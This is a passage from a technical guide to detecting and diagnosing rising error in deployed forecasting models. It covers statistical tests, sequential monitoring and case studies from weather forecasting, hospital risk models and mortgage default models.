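0.5 × (0.1 × 0.81² + 0.9 × 0.01²) + 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.0641.

The variance is therefore 0.0641 − 0.17² = 0.0352, which gives a standard deviation of 0.19 for a single case. With 1,000 cases per quarter,

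standard error of one quarter's score = √(0.0352 / 1,000) = 0.0059

standard error of the difference between two quarters = √2 × 0.0059 = 0.0084.

Two quarters will differ by more than 0.016 through chance alone about one time in 20. A rise of 0.04 is nearly five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it. With 100 cases per quarter, the standard error is about 0.026, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect a real rise of 0.04 only about a third of the time.

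A result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) make this point about central banks in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*. Standard procedures put a lot of weight on avoiding false alarms, which leaves them little power to detect a breakdown in a short record. They propose setting the threshold with the policy consequences of a missed breakdown in mind.

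The terms of Murphy's decomposition have sampling errors too. In Siegert's simulation, the calibration error estimated from 250 forecasts had a standard error of about 0.013. The difference between two such estimates would have a standard error of about 0.018, more than half the true calibration error of 0.034. Even for the ten-year Dresden record, the corrected calibration error is indistinguishable from zero because it is smaller than its standard error of 0.0005. Discrimination in the same record is clearly above zero, at 0.054 with a standard error of 0.003.

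### Scoring two models on the same cases

Much of the chance variation in a score comes from which outcomes occurred, and two models scored on the same cases share those outcomes. Suppose a team runs the broken-input model, which forecasts 0.3 for everyone, alongside a correct copy.

| Case | Share of cases | Broken model's error | Correct model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, event | 5% | 0.49 | 0.81 | −0.32 |
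| Group A, no event | 45% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Group B, event | 25% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Group B, no event | 25% | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |

The average difference is 0.04 and the average squared difference is 0.0288, so the variance is 0.0288 − 0.04² = 0.0272. With 1,000 shared cases,

standard error of the paired difference = √(0.0272 / 1,000) = 0.0052.

Scoring the models on separate samples of 1,000 would give 0.0083. To match the paired comparison, each separate sample would need about 2,500 cases.

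Scoring both models on the same cases helps more when the models are more alike. The crude model that forecasts 0.2 and 0.4 is only 0.01 worse than the correct one. On 1,000 shared cases, the standard error of that gap is 0.0026, so the gap is nearly four standard errors. On separate samples, the standard error would be 0.0079 and the gap would be about 1.3 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance.

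### When 1,000 cases count as 345

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but cases that share a cause tend to have similar outcomes. This happens with patients in one hospital outbreak, borrowers in one recession, and forecasts for one storm. The Hurricane Center's 64 five-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed in 2025 therefore contained much less information than 64 forecasts for separate storms would have.

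Suppose the 1,000 cases come in 50 clusters of 20, and the errors of any two cases in a cluster have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as with independent cases. This factor grows with cluster size, so even a weak correlation matters if the clusters are large. Here the effective sample size is 1,000/2.9, or about 345, and the standard error of the difference between quarters rises from 0.0084 to 0.0143.

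*Block resampling* estimates the standard error of a score when cases are correlated, without a formula for the correlation. The analyst divides the record into blocks that are roughly independent, such as whole storms, outbreaks or months. She draws blocks at random with replacement until she has as many as in the original record, recalculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the recalculated scores estimates the standard error. To compare two models, she keeps both forecasts for each case together so the comparison stays paired.

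Blocks that are too short separate related cases and make the standard error too small, while blocks that are too long leave too few to resample. If a bank's records include only one recession, it has only one block of that kind, so resampling can't show how much its model's error would vary from one recession to another.

### Testing whether two forecasts are equally accurate

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the test rejects only when the data would be unlikely if the claim were true. The tests used on forecasts have different null hypotheses, and analysts can go wrong by running a valid test whose null hypothesis doesn't match their question.

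Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, test the null hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate. The test works with any measure of error and allows successive errors to be correlated. It takes the difference in error for each case, averages the differences, and divides by a standard error:

test statistic = average difference / √(V/n).

Here n is the number of cases, and V is the variance of the differences plus twice the sum of their covariances with earlier differences. With independent cases, the test is the same as the paired comparison above, and the statistic for the broken model is 0.04/0.0052 = 7.7. If the correlation between differences were 0.5 at one step apart and halved with each further step, V would triple and the statistic would fall to 4.4.

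The test can miss a real difference when one forecast's advantage changes over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that the usual estimate of V then becomes much too large because it includes the changing advantage as long-lasting noise. They measure the noise around a local average of the differences instead of the overall average. Their null hypothesis is that the forecasts are equally accurate on average over the period, even if each was better at some point.

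An average over the whole period may hide changes in forecast performance. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, therefore test the stricter null hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate at every point in time. Their *fluctuation test* calculates a statistic like Diebold and Mariano's in a moving window, then compares the largest value with a threshold that accounts for the number of windows.

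*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) applies the fluctuation test to two monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. One forecast used the difference in interest rates between the two countries, and the other was a random walk, which always predicts no change. Their mean squared errors were nearly equal, at 0.0249 and 0.0245, and tests of average accuracy found no significant difference. The fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate forecast had been better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

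The fluctuation test would also reject equal accuracy if one model always led by the same amount. To look for a change in the lead, the analyst can test whether the average difference in error shifted at some date. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend standard tests for such shifts, partly because they find the fluctuation test can have low power.

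### Testing for a forecast breakdown

An analyst with no second forecast can compare a model's error with the error expected from its past performance. *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) defines a breakdown as an error on new data that is significantly larger than the error on the data used to fit the model. The *surprise loss* is the first error minus the second, and the null hypothesis is that its average is zero.

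The 2005 working version of the paper splits the expected surprise into parts. For a linear regression scored by squared error, the split is approximately

average surprise = rise in noise variance + error from changed coefficients + 2kσ²/m,

where k is the number of coefficients, σ² is the original noise variance and m is the number of observations used to fit them. The first part is a change in irreducible error, and the second is excess error because the model is out of date. The third is *overfitting*. A regression with 10 coefficients, 200 observations and a noise variance of 1 will have an average squared error of about 0.95 on the data it was fitted to and 1.05 on new data, even if nothing has changed.

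The analyst can estimate the overfitting and subtract it, which Giacomini and Rossi recommend when the fitting sample is small. But she can measure only the sum of the other two parts, noisier outcomes and changed coefficients. If the average surprise is 0.30 and overfitting accounts for 0.10, the remaining 0.20 could come from either or both. Giacomini and Rossi acknowledge in the working version that the test cannot distinguish between types of instability, so a breakdown does not necessarily mean that the model should be changed.

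Giacomini and Rossi suggest looking for causes by regressing the surprise losses on other variables. They found some evidence of a breakdown in Phillips curve forecasts of US inflation, and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set policy. This evidence about causes is useful, but it comes from the added variables, not the test.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

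If an analyst runs a 5% test once, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. If she tests each week's new cases separately for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If she instead tests all the data so far each week, the chance still rises, but more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data.

In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated two equally good forecasts over 600 periods. An ordinary test rejected the null hypothesis 12% of the time, instead of 5%, when it could also be stopped after 150, 300 or 450 periods.

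One solution is to raise the threshold. *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) proposes a monitoring test for two models that have performed equally well so far. Its 5% threshold starts at 2.80 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single test, and reaches 2.92 when the record has doubled in length. Like most older tests, the test relies on approximations that hold only in large samples.

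Newer methods use *e-values*. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse if the hypothesis is true. The analyst starts with $1 and stakes all her wealth on each new bet, so her wealth is the product of the e-values so far. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that her wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often she checks. She can therefore stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as she has $20.

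Suppose the null hypothesis is that the broken model is at least as good as the correct copy. For a case in group B, where the forecasts are 0.3 and 0.5, one of Henzi and Ziegel's e-values multiplies her wealth by 1.25 if the event happens and by 0.83 if it does not. The two forecasts would have the same expected Brier score if the true probability were halfway between them, at 0.4, and the bet is exactly fair at that point:

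0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 1.

The true probability is 0.5, so the expected multiplier is 1.04. In group A, the multiplier is 0.5 for an event and 1.125 for a non-event, and its expected value is 1.06. Her wealth would typically pass $20 after about 100 cases.

### Rain forecasts at Brussels airport

Henzi and Ziegel compared two statistical methods for turning ECMWF's ensemble into a probability of rain, one general-purpose and one designed for rainfall. The table shows the results for about 1,700 days at Brussels airport. The p-values come from a Diebold–Mariano test of the null hypothesis that the general-purpose method is at least as good as the rainfall method.

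| Days ahead | Brier score, general method | Brier score, rainfall method | e-value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.117 | 0.00 | 0.9998 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.152 | 0.145 | 4.8 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.161 | 17.0 | 0.0002 |

The rainfall method did worse one day ahead and better five days ahead. Both approaches show this pattern, but the e-value for five days ahead falls just short of 20, while the p-value is far below 0.05. Protection against repeated checking therefore reduces power. The loss is greater at longer lead times, because the outcomes of several forecasts are always still unknown and the bets cannot follow one another directly.

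### At every moment or on average

Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that one forecast is at least as good as the other at *all* times. Rejecting it shows only that the second forecast was better at some point. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than another every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test would correctly reject the hypothesis that she is never better, which could mislead someone choosing between the two.

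Choe and Ramdas instead test whether one forecaster is no better than the other *on average*. They also construct a *confidence sequence*, a range for the average difference that they recalculate after each outcome. With 95% probability, the range contains the true average difference at every point in the record, not just at a single point chosen in advance.

A test of the method compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds were better on average, but the sequence showed this clearly only from about the 10,000th game. Small differences in skill can take years to establish, even with paired forecasts and thousands of outcomes.

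Related methods test other null hypotheses. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to check continuously whether forecasts are calibrated. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the comparison to many forecasters at once and applies it to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and wind gusts.

### Alarms for harmful shifts

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a sequential test for deployed models. Many changes in the data do no harm, so the test tracks the model's error rather than its inputs. The null hypothesis is that the error on new data exceeds the error on the original data by no more than a chosen tolerance.

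The analyst first calculates an upper limit for the original error. After each new outcome, she updates a lower limit for the new error, using a confidence sequence so that she can check as often as she likes. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. If the upper limit is 0.18 and the tolerance is 0.02, the lower limit has to pass 0.20. If the model's expected error had risen to 0.21, it might take a few thousand cases to trigger the alarm.

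If the data may keep drifting, the method tests the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. If a model works well for 10,000 cases and its error then rises by 0.04, the average has risen by less than 0.004 after another 1,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and sounding the alarm when any of them rejects. False alarms will then eventually occur, so the guarantee is about the average time between them. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another such detector and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the error rises more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) continues this line of work.

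In this literature, "harmful" means that the error rose for any reason, so the harder mix would eventually set off the alarm even for a perfect model.

### A significant rise in error or a significant fall in skill

The breakdown test and the harmful-shift test both check whether a model's own error has risen. A significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the rise could still come from harder cases or noisier outcomes. A test of the model's skill has to measure how much more accurate the model is than a reference forecast.

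The next table shows the difference, using the crude frozen model as the reference. The model's lead is the crude model's error minus the model's own error, and it starts at 0.01. Each entry is the expected change between two quarters of 1,000 cases each, followed by its standard error.

| What happened | Change in the model's error | Change in its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mix (75% in group B) | +0.04 ± 0.007 | 0 ± 0.004 |
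| Broken input | +0.04 ± 0.008 | −0.04 ± 0.004 |
| Broken input and easier mix (25% in group B) | 0 ± 0.008 | −0.04 ± 0.003 |

A test of the model's error would raise a false alarm in the first row, where the model is working perfectly, and miss the failure in the third. A test of the model's lead over the reference gets all three rows right. It is also more sensitive, because in the second row the lead falls by about eleven standard errors while the error rises by only five. Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure works for any bounded measure of error, so an analyst can apply it to the difference between the model's error and the reference's and keep its protection against false alarms from repeated checking.

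Even when a fall in the lead is significant, what it means depends on the reference. Rossi shows that a correct model's lead over a forecast that ignores the inputs can change just because the inputs vary more or less than before. In the harder mix, a correct model's lead over the base rate falls from 0.04 to 0.03, which would be nearly five standard errors with 10,000 cases per quarter.

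## Diagnosing a deployed model whose error has risen

When a deployed model's error rises, the analyst should first look for faults in the records and the software, because these are the easiest to check and later checks depend on them. For example, a model refitted to misrecorded outcomes will fit the mistakes, and the analyst may conclude that the world has changed.

### Eight steps

1. Check the recording of outcomes and inputs. The analyst can compare a sample of records with the original documents, have two people record the same outcomes independently, and list any changes in codes or definitions. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give two hospital examples. A routine software update can change the definition of an input, and payment rules that favour sepsis have led hospitals to document it more often. If the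 records are sound, the rise is not just an artefact of measurement.

2. Rerun the archived model on the logged inputs. If the results differ from the forecasts it issued, the software or the model version has changed. Then rebuild the inputs from the original records and run the model again. A lower error on the rebuilt inputs points to a fault in the live data feed. For the Michigan hospital-infection model, this test traced only a small part of the rise to the feed.

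3. Split the score into calibration error, discrimination and outcome uncertainty, using the same method for both periods. If calibration error hasn't risen, recalibration won't reverse the rise.

4. Compare the realised score with the self-expected score, which is what the model would get if its forecasts were right. If both have risen by the same amount and the calibration curve still looks good, the model probably received harder cases. If only the realised score has risen, a harder mix is unlikely to be the main cause.

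5. Score a naive reference and a frozen one on the same cases. If the model's lead over a frozen reference with its own intact inputs is unchanged, a fault in the model alone is unlikely. Both could still be out of date.

6. Refit the model to recent data, with the same inputs and a similar number of cases, and test it on recent cases that it did not train on. If it does no better than the old model, ageing is unlikely to explain the rise.

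7. Estimate the irreducible error in both periods, for instance from how often near-identical cases have different outcomes. If the estimate has not risen, noisier outcomes become a less likely explanation.

8. Test the differences. Each comparison needs a standard error that allows for related cases and repeated checks. It is worth testing the original rise before starting, because if chance could easily explain it, waiting for more cases may be better than looking for a cause.

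If a model might be causing harm, staff can switch it off before finishing all eight steps and find the cause later.

### A rise with several causes

Suppose three things happen to the two-group model in the same year. A faulty data feed makes every forecast 0.2 too high, group B grows from half of the cases to three quarters, and the true probability in group A rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The analyst would get these scores:

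| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Last year's, on last year's cases | 0.17 |
| This year's, as issued | 0.26 |
| Old model, rerun on intact inputs | 0.23 |
| Refitted model, on intact inputs | 0.2275 |
| Self-expected score of the rerun forecasts | 0.21 |

Repairing the feed would lower the score by 0.03, and retraining would then lower it by another 0.0025. The harder mix accounts for 0.04 of the remaining 0.0575 rise (the increase in the self-expected score from 0.17 to 0.21), and noisier outcomes in group A account for the other 0.0175.

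If the analyst had refitted the model without repairing the feed, the new model would have learned to offset the fault and would also have scored 0.2275. She would have credited refitting with the improvement of 0.0325. Once someone repaired the feed, the new model's forecasts would have been too low.

### Matching the action to the cause

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
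| The rise disappears when staff correct a sample of outcomes | Outcome recording changed | Correct the records and rescore both periods under one definition |
| The archived model does better on rebuilt inputs than it did live | Faulty feed or software | Repair it, then score again before retraining |
| Calibration error rose, but the model ranks cases as well as a refitted one does | Probabilities out of date | Recalibrate |
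| A refitted model ranks cases better on the same inputs | Relationship between inputs and outcomes changed | Retrain |
| Self-expected and realised scores rose together, and refitting does not help | Harder cases | Keep the model, report results by group, and seek new inputs for the hard group |
| Estimated noise rose, the records are sound, and refitting does not help | Noisier outcomes | Seek new inputs, or state more uncertainty and rely less on the forecasts |
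| Events became rarer mainly among cases that staff acted on | Interventions prevented events | Estimate the risk without the intervention before retraining |
| The rise is within the range of chance | No change established | Keep the model and collect more cases |

For yes-or-no events, stating more uncertainty usually means moving probabilities closer to the base rate, and for quantities it means giving wider ranges. People may also need to change how they use the forecasts. For example, a bank that automatically approved loans below a certain forecast risk could send borderline applications to a loan officer instead.

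### What to log from the first day

Most of these steps are impossible if nobody kept the necessary records. The log should include:

- the inputs exactly as the model received them, with the time of each, and a link to the original records
- the model version, its settings, and the code that prepared its inputs
- the forecast as issued, any adjustment that a person made, and the action that followed
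- each outcome, the definition in force, the date it became known, and any later correction
- cases that the model scored but whose outcomes nobody could observe, such as rejected loan applicants
- forecasts from the naive and frozen references for the same cases
- the dates of changes to software, laboratory tests, diagnosis codes, prices and policies.

The organisation also needs to archive working copies of the model and its training data. ECMWF's framework for building learned weather models catalogues both so that developers can trace how each forecast was produced (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS Single 1.1.0*).

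### Rain from a clear sky

ECMWF began running its learned model AIFS operationally on 25 February 2025. The new version was the first to include soil moisture, and like other versions it took its starting conditions from ECMWF's physics-based system. Its forecasts soon showed rain falling day after day at fixed points, including one in the Fens in England and one in southern Mongolia, even under high pressure with no cloud. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*.

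*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) gives two causes. An upgrade to the physics-based system had changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions, and AIFS had learned an unphysical relationship between soil moisture and rainfall, so it could forecast rain because of the state of the soil. ECMWF attributes this relationship to training that put too much emphasis on predicting soil moisture.

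The upgrade was probably the one in November 2024, which, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter #181*, made several changes to how the system represents the land surface. If so, the soil moisture had already changed when AIFS became operational. Moldovan and colleagues evaluated the model mainly on forecasts for 2023, which could not have shown how it would respond to the new fields.

ECMWF dealt with both causes. It corrected the starting conditions, probably through the emergency fix to soil moisture that ECMWF (2025) dates to 14 May 2025. It also retrained AIFS with one hundredth of the previous weight on soil moisture, which removed the false rain. Running the old and new versions of AIFS on both the faulty and the corrected soil moisture could show how much each fix contributed.

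Average error would have been a poor way to detect this fault. ECMWF describes the retrained model's skill as "equivalent (but not identical)" to the old one's, and each forecast covers more than 500,000 points, so a few wet spots hardly affect the average. A map of accumulated rain showed the problem clearly. An automatic check for repeated rain without cloud might also have found it.

A notice from ECMWF (2025) gives 31 July 2025 as the start date of the retrained version, 1.1, but the version history in ECMWF's *AIFS ENS* gives 27 August. An analyst comparing errors before and after the change would need to know which version produced the August forecasts, so each forecast should carry its version number.

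### Preparing AIFS for the next upgrade

The physics-based system's next upgrade, in 2026, would have made AIFS's forecasts worse. Chantry, Clare and colleagues used five months of data from prototypes of the upgraded system to adapt the next version, AIFS 2 (*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, 2026). When they fine-tuned on the prototype data alone at the end of training, AIFS either overfitted or failed to learn the new conditions, depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Mixing the prototype data with older operational data in the final stage of training worked better.

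Chantry and colleagues then made two comparisons. In the first, they started AIFS 2 from the new system's estimate of the current weather and version 1.1 from the old system's, and scored each forecast against its own system's estimates. AIFS 2 mostly did better over the first five days, but its errors for Arctic temperatures near the ground were up to 30% larger. This comparison changed the model, its inputs and the estimates used for scoring at the same time.

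In the second comparison, both versions started from the new estimate and were scored against it, and AIFS 2 did better overall. The new version was therefore the right choice once the inputs changed, even though its Arctic forecasts looked worse than the old service's. Chantry and colleagues think AIFS 2 had not fully learned the temperatures produced by the upgraded system's new treatment of snow on sea ice. They expect more data, covering more of the year, to improve the next version.

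Part of the change in error was also deliberate. AIFS 2 smooths its forecasts less, which slightly worsens some scores, but Chantry and colleagues consider these forecasts more useful.

### Hospital models that overestimated risk

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained models on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to the review *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk while the share of patients with the condition fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

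A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have seen no problem. The raw Brier score could have improved even as the probabilities became less accurate, because outcome uncertainty fell from 0.071 to 0.058 as the condition became rarer. Splitting the score into its components would have shown the growing calibration error.

Since the ranking was stable, recalibration was a sensible first remedy. Davis and colleagues recommend updating models when their performance changes quickly, not only at fixed intervals of a year or two. Calibration loss also depends on the type of model. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a comparison of seven methods on data from the same hospital system, random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions.

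The review's second example shows why a single correction may not last. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers tracked its forecasts for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Forecast risk divided by observed deaths | 1.4 | 2.7 |

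Patients' predicted risk rose over the period, yet fewer died. A change in case mix alone can't explain this, because it would have raised deaths along with the forecasts. Better care is a plausible explanation, and more thorough recording of risk factors may also have raised the forecasts. A hospital that scaled the forecasts to match observed deaths at the start and kept that correction would still have predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred at the end.

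### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a widely used sepsis model after nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious. They attribute them to changes in the hospital's patients during the pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested sepsis could now be due to COVID-19.

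Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's. The daily total rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though there were far fewer patients. Cancelled operations can explain only part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only from 9% to 14%, but it rose to 21%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker or different patients, or from changes in how staff recorded their condition.

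The counts alone do not show that the model's error rose. If the additional patients had sepsis, the alerts were correct and there were more cases. If they had fevers from COVID-19 but no bacterial sepsis, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed, as Finlayson and colleagues describe. Reviewing the records of a random sample of patients, with and without alerts, would distinguish these explanations.

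The hospital did not have to diagnose the model before turning off its alerts. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that hospitals had designed their responses to the alerts for bacterial sepsis. The hospital could still have run the model silently to find out whether its forecasts remained useful.

### A mortgage model left unchanged for years

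From 2002 to 2008, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, a US regulator, used a statistical model of mortgage defaults to help decide how much capital Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed. These two companies guaranteed or owned a large share of American mortgages. The regulator had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed the forecasts in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* and found that actual defaults in the housing crisis were about four to five times the number predicted.

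Refitting the same model every quarter on a moving sample of recent loans greatly improved the forecasts, and the refitted model's expected defaults began to rise substantially in 2005. Much of the original model's error was therefore excess error due to its age. Adding inputs such as credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income improved the forecasts further by lowering the irreducible error, which retraining alone cannot do.

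The regulator used the model in a *stress test*, which calculates losses under an assumed economic downturn. With the original model, the legal minimum capital for the mortgage guarantees appeared adequate until mid-2008. The government took control of both companies that September. The updated model with extra inputs would have shown a shortfall a year earlier.

The assumed downturn was also too mild. In the regulator's scenario, house prices rose for the first ten quarters and then fell 11% from their peak, compared with 18% in the actual crisis. Given the actual path of prices, the improved model would have shown the shortfall at the end of 2006. But nobody knew that path then, so this last gain relies on hindsight. Frame and colleagues do not consider the mild scenario proof of a bad test, since a test severe enough to prevent any failure might cost more than it was worth.

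The regulator left the model unchanged partly because the law required it to publish the model in full, which made revisions cumbersome. An organisation that has to publish its model could avoid this by also publishing, in advance, a rule for when and how it will refit the model.

### Why the same credit score came to mean something else

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) offers an explanation for similar failures in models of subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had less reason to collect information that investors could not verify, such as a loan officer's view of whether an applicant might lose her job. As a result, new borrowers were riskier than earlier borrowers who looked the same on paper.

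In 1997, borrowers' credit scores and the size of their loans relative to the value of their homes explained 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were relying much less on other information. A default model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 underpredicted defaults on later loans, especially for borrowers with little documentation. As a check, Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model to earlier loans. Its average error was close to zero on loans from 1999 and 2000, before loan sales grew substantially.

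Falling house prices could also have caused defaults, so they refitted the model on a moving window and added the change in house prices over the two years after each loan. About half of the prediction error remained. The test was demanding because it gave the model future prices that no lender could have known.

However, loan sales are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) studied mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 and found that default models also failed on later loans, after the market for privately packaged subprime mortgages had collapsed. Both logistic regression and machine-learning methods deteriorated quickly. They argue that the link between a borrower's details at the start of a loan and later shocks, such as falling house prices, changes with the economy. Training on loans from both good and bad years generally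 made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Kiefer and Mayock count a mortgage as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower falls at least 90 days behind or something worse happens. A bank using this definition in January 2007 would have complete outcomes only for loans made by January 2005. A model refitted on complete data would therefore leave out loans made in the previous two years.

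Scoring a model on incomplete outcomes can make its error appear to change even when its skill has not. Suppose half of all events in the two-group example happen in the first year and half in the second. If the analyst scores the newest cases after one year and counts every unresolved case as a non-event, the Brier score is 0.15, which is better than the 0.17 she would get with complete outcomes. If she leaves out the unresolved cases, only events remain and the score is 0.34.

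A fair comparison follows every group of loans for the same length of time. For example, the analyst could compare defaults within six months for loans made in each quarter. This gives an earlier warning, but it requires a separate forecast of six-month risk, and early defaults may have different causes from later ones.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted cases

A lender does not find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Its model's performance score therefore depends partly on the lender's acceptance policy, and a change in that policy can look like a change in the model.

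Suppose group B consists of two equal halves with default risks of 0.1 and 0.9, and a loan officer can tell them apart but does not record how. At first she rejects the riskier half, so accepted borrowers in both groups have a risk of 0.1. A model trained on their outcomes forecasts 0.1 for everyone and scores 0.09. The lender then stops using loan officers, and the average risk in group B rises to 0.5. With equal numbers of accepted borrowers in each group, the score rises to 0.25.

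Refitting would reduce the score to 0.17, but returning it to 0.09 would require the loan officer's knowledge. The recorded inputs would not reveal the change, because they look the same as before for accepted applicants in group B. Rajan and colleagues describe this kind of change.

Lenders sometimes estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved from the outcomes of similar accepted ones. In this example, that would give a risk of 0.1 for rejected applicants whose true risk was 0.9. A more reliable method is to accept a small random sample of applicants who would otherwise have been rejected. If the lender accepts one in 50 of them, each accepted applicant can count as 50 cases in the evaluation. Some of these loans will lose money, and the heavy weights make the estimate noisy, so the lender has to decide how much the information is worth.

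### Forecasts that prevent the event

A hospital's forecast, unlike a weather forecast, may lead staff to prevent the event it predicts. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating an emergency department model, warns that using such a model can worsen its measured performance by changing the mix of patients and the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

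Suppose every patient in group B gets a forecast of 0.5, which triggers a treatment that halves the risk to 0.25. The forecast was right about what would have happened without treatment, but now it looks too high. The group's Brier score does not show this, because it is 0.25 with or without treatment.

Retraining could then do harm. The new model would forecast 0.25 for group B, and if staff treat only patients with a forecast above 0.4, they would stop treating this group. The risk would return to 0.5, because the old model's higher forecasts had prompted the treatment that reduced it.

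Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. If staff run more tests on flagged patients, they will find and record more cases of the condition among them, while missing some among the rest.

To avoid these mistakes, the hospital has to decide whether the model should forecast the risk with or without treatment, and record who received treatment and why. Comparing treated and untreated patients is not enough, because staff tend to treat those who look sicker. The hospital can get better evidence by running the model for a period before showing staff its forecasts, or by introducing alerts on different wards at different times. If nobody knows whether the alerts help, the hospital could show them for a random half of eligible patients and compare the results.

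### What regulators ask for

Rules for deployed models generally call for monitoring performance, but include less on how to explain a change in it. US bank regulators came closest to asking for a reference forecast in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They told banks to compare forecasts with outcomes and to benchmark their models against other models or data. But a bank can benchmark in this sense by checking only whether two models give similar outputs, without scoring both against the same outcomes.

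The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and requires the systems to keep logs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, published in 2023, also calls for monitoring in use. Neither specifically requires a naive or frozen reference. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices concentrates on updates, and lets manufacturers seek advance approval for changes if they explain how they will develop and test them.

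An organisation could therefore meet a general duty to monitor by plotting its model's raw error every month, even though the chart would not show whether a rise in error came from a worse model or harder cases.
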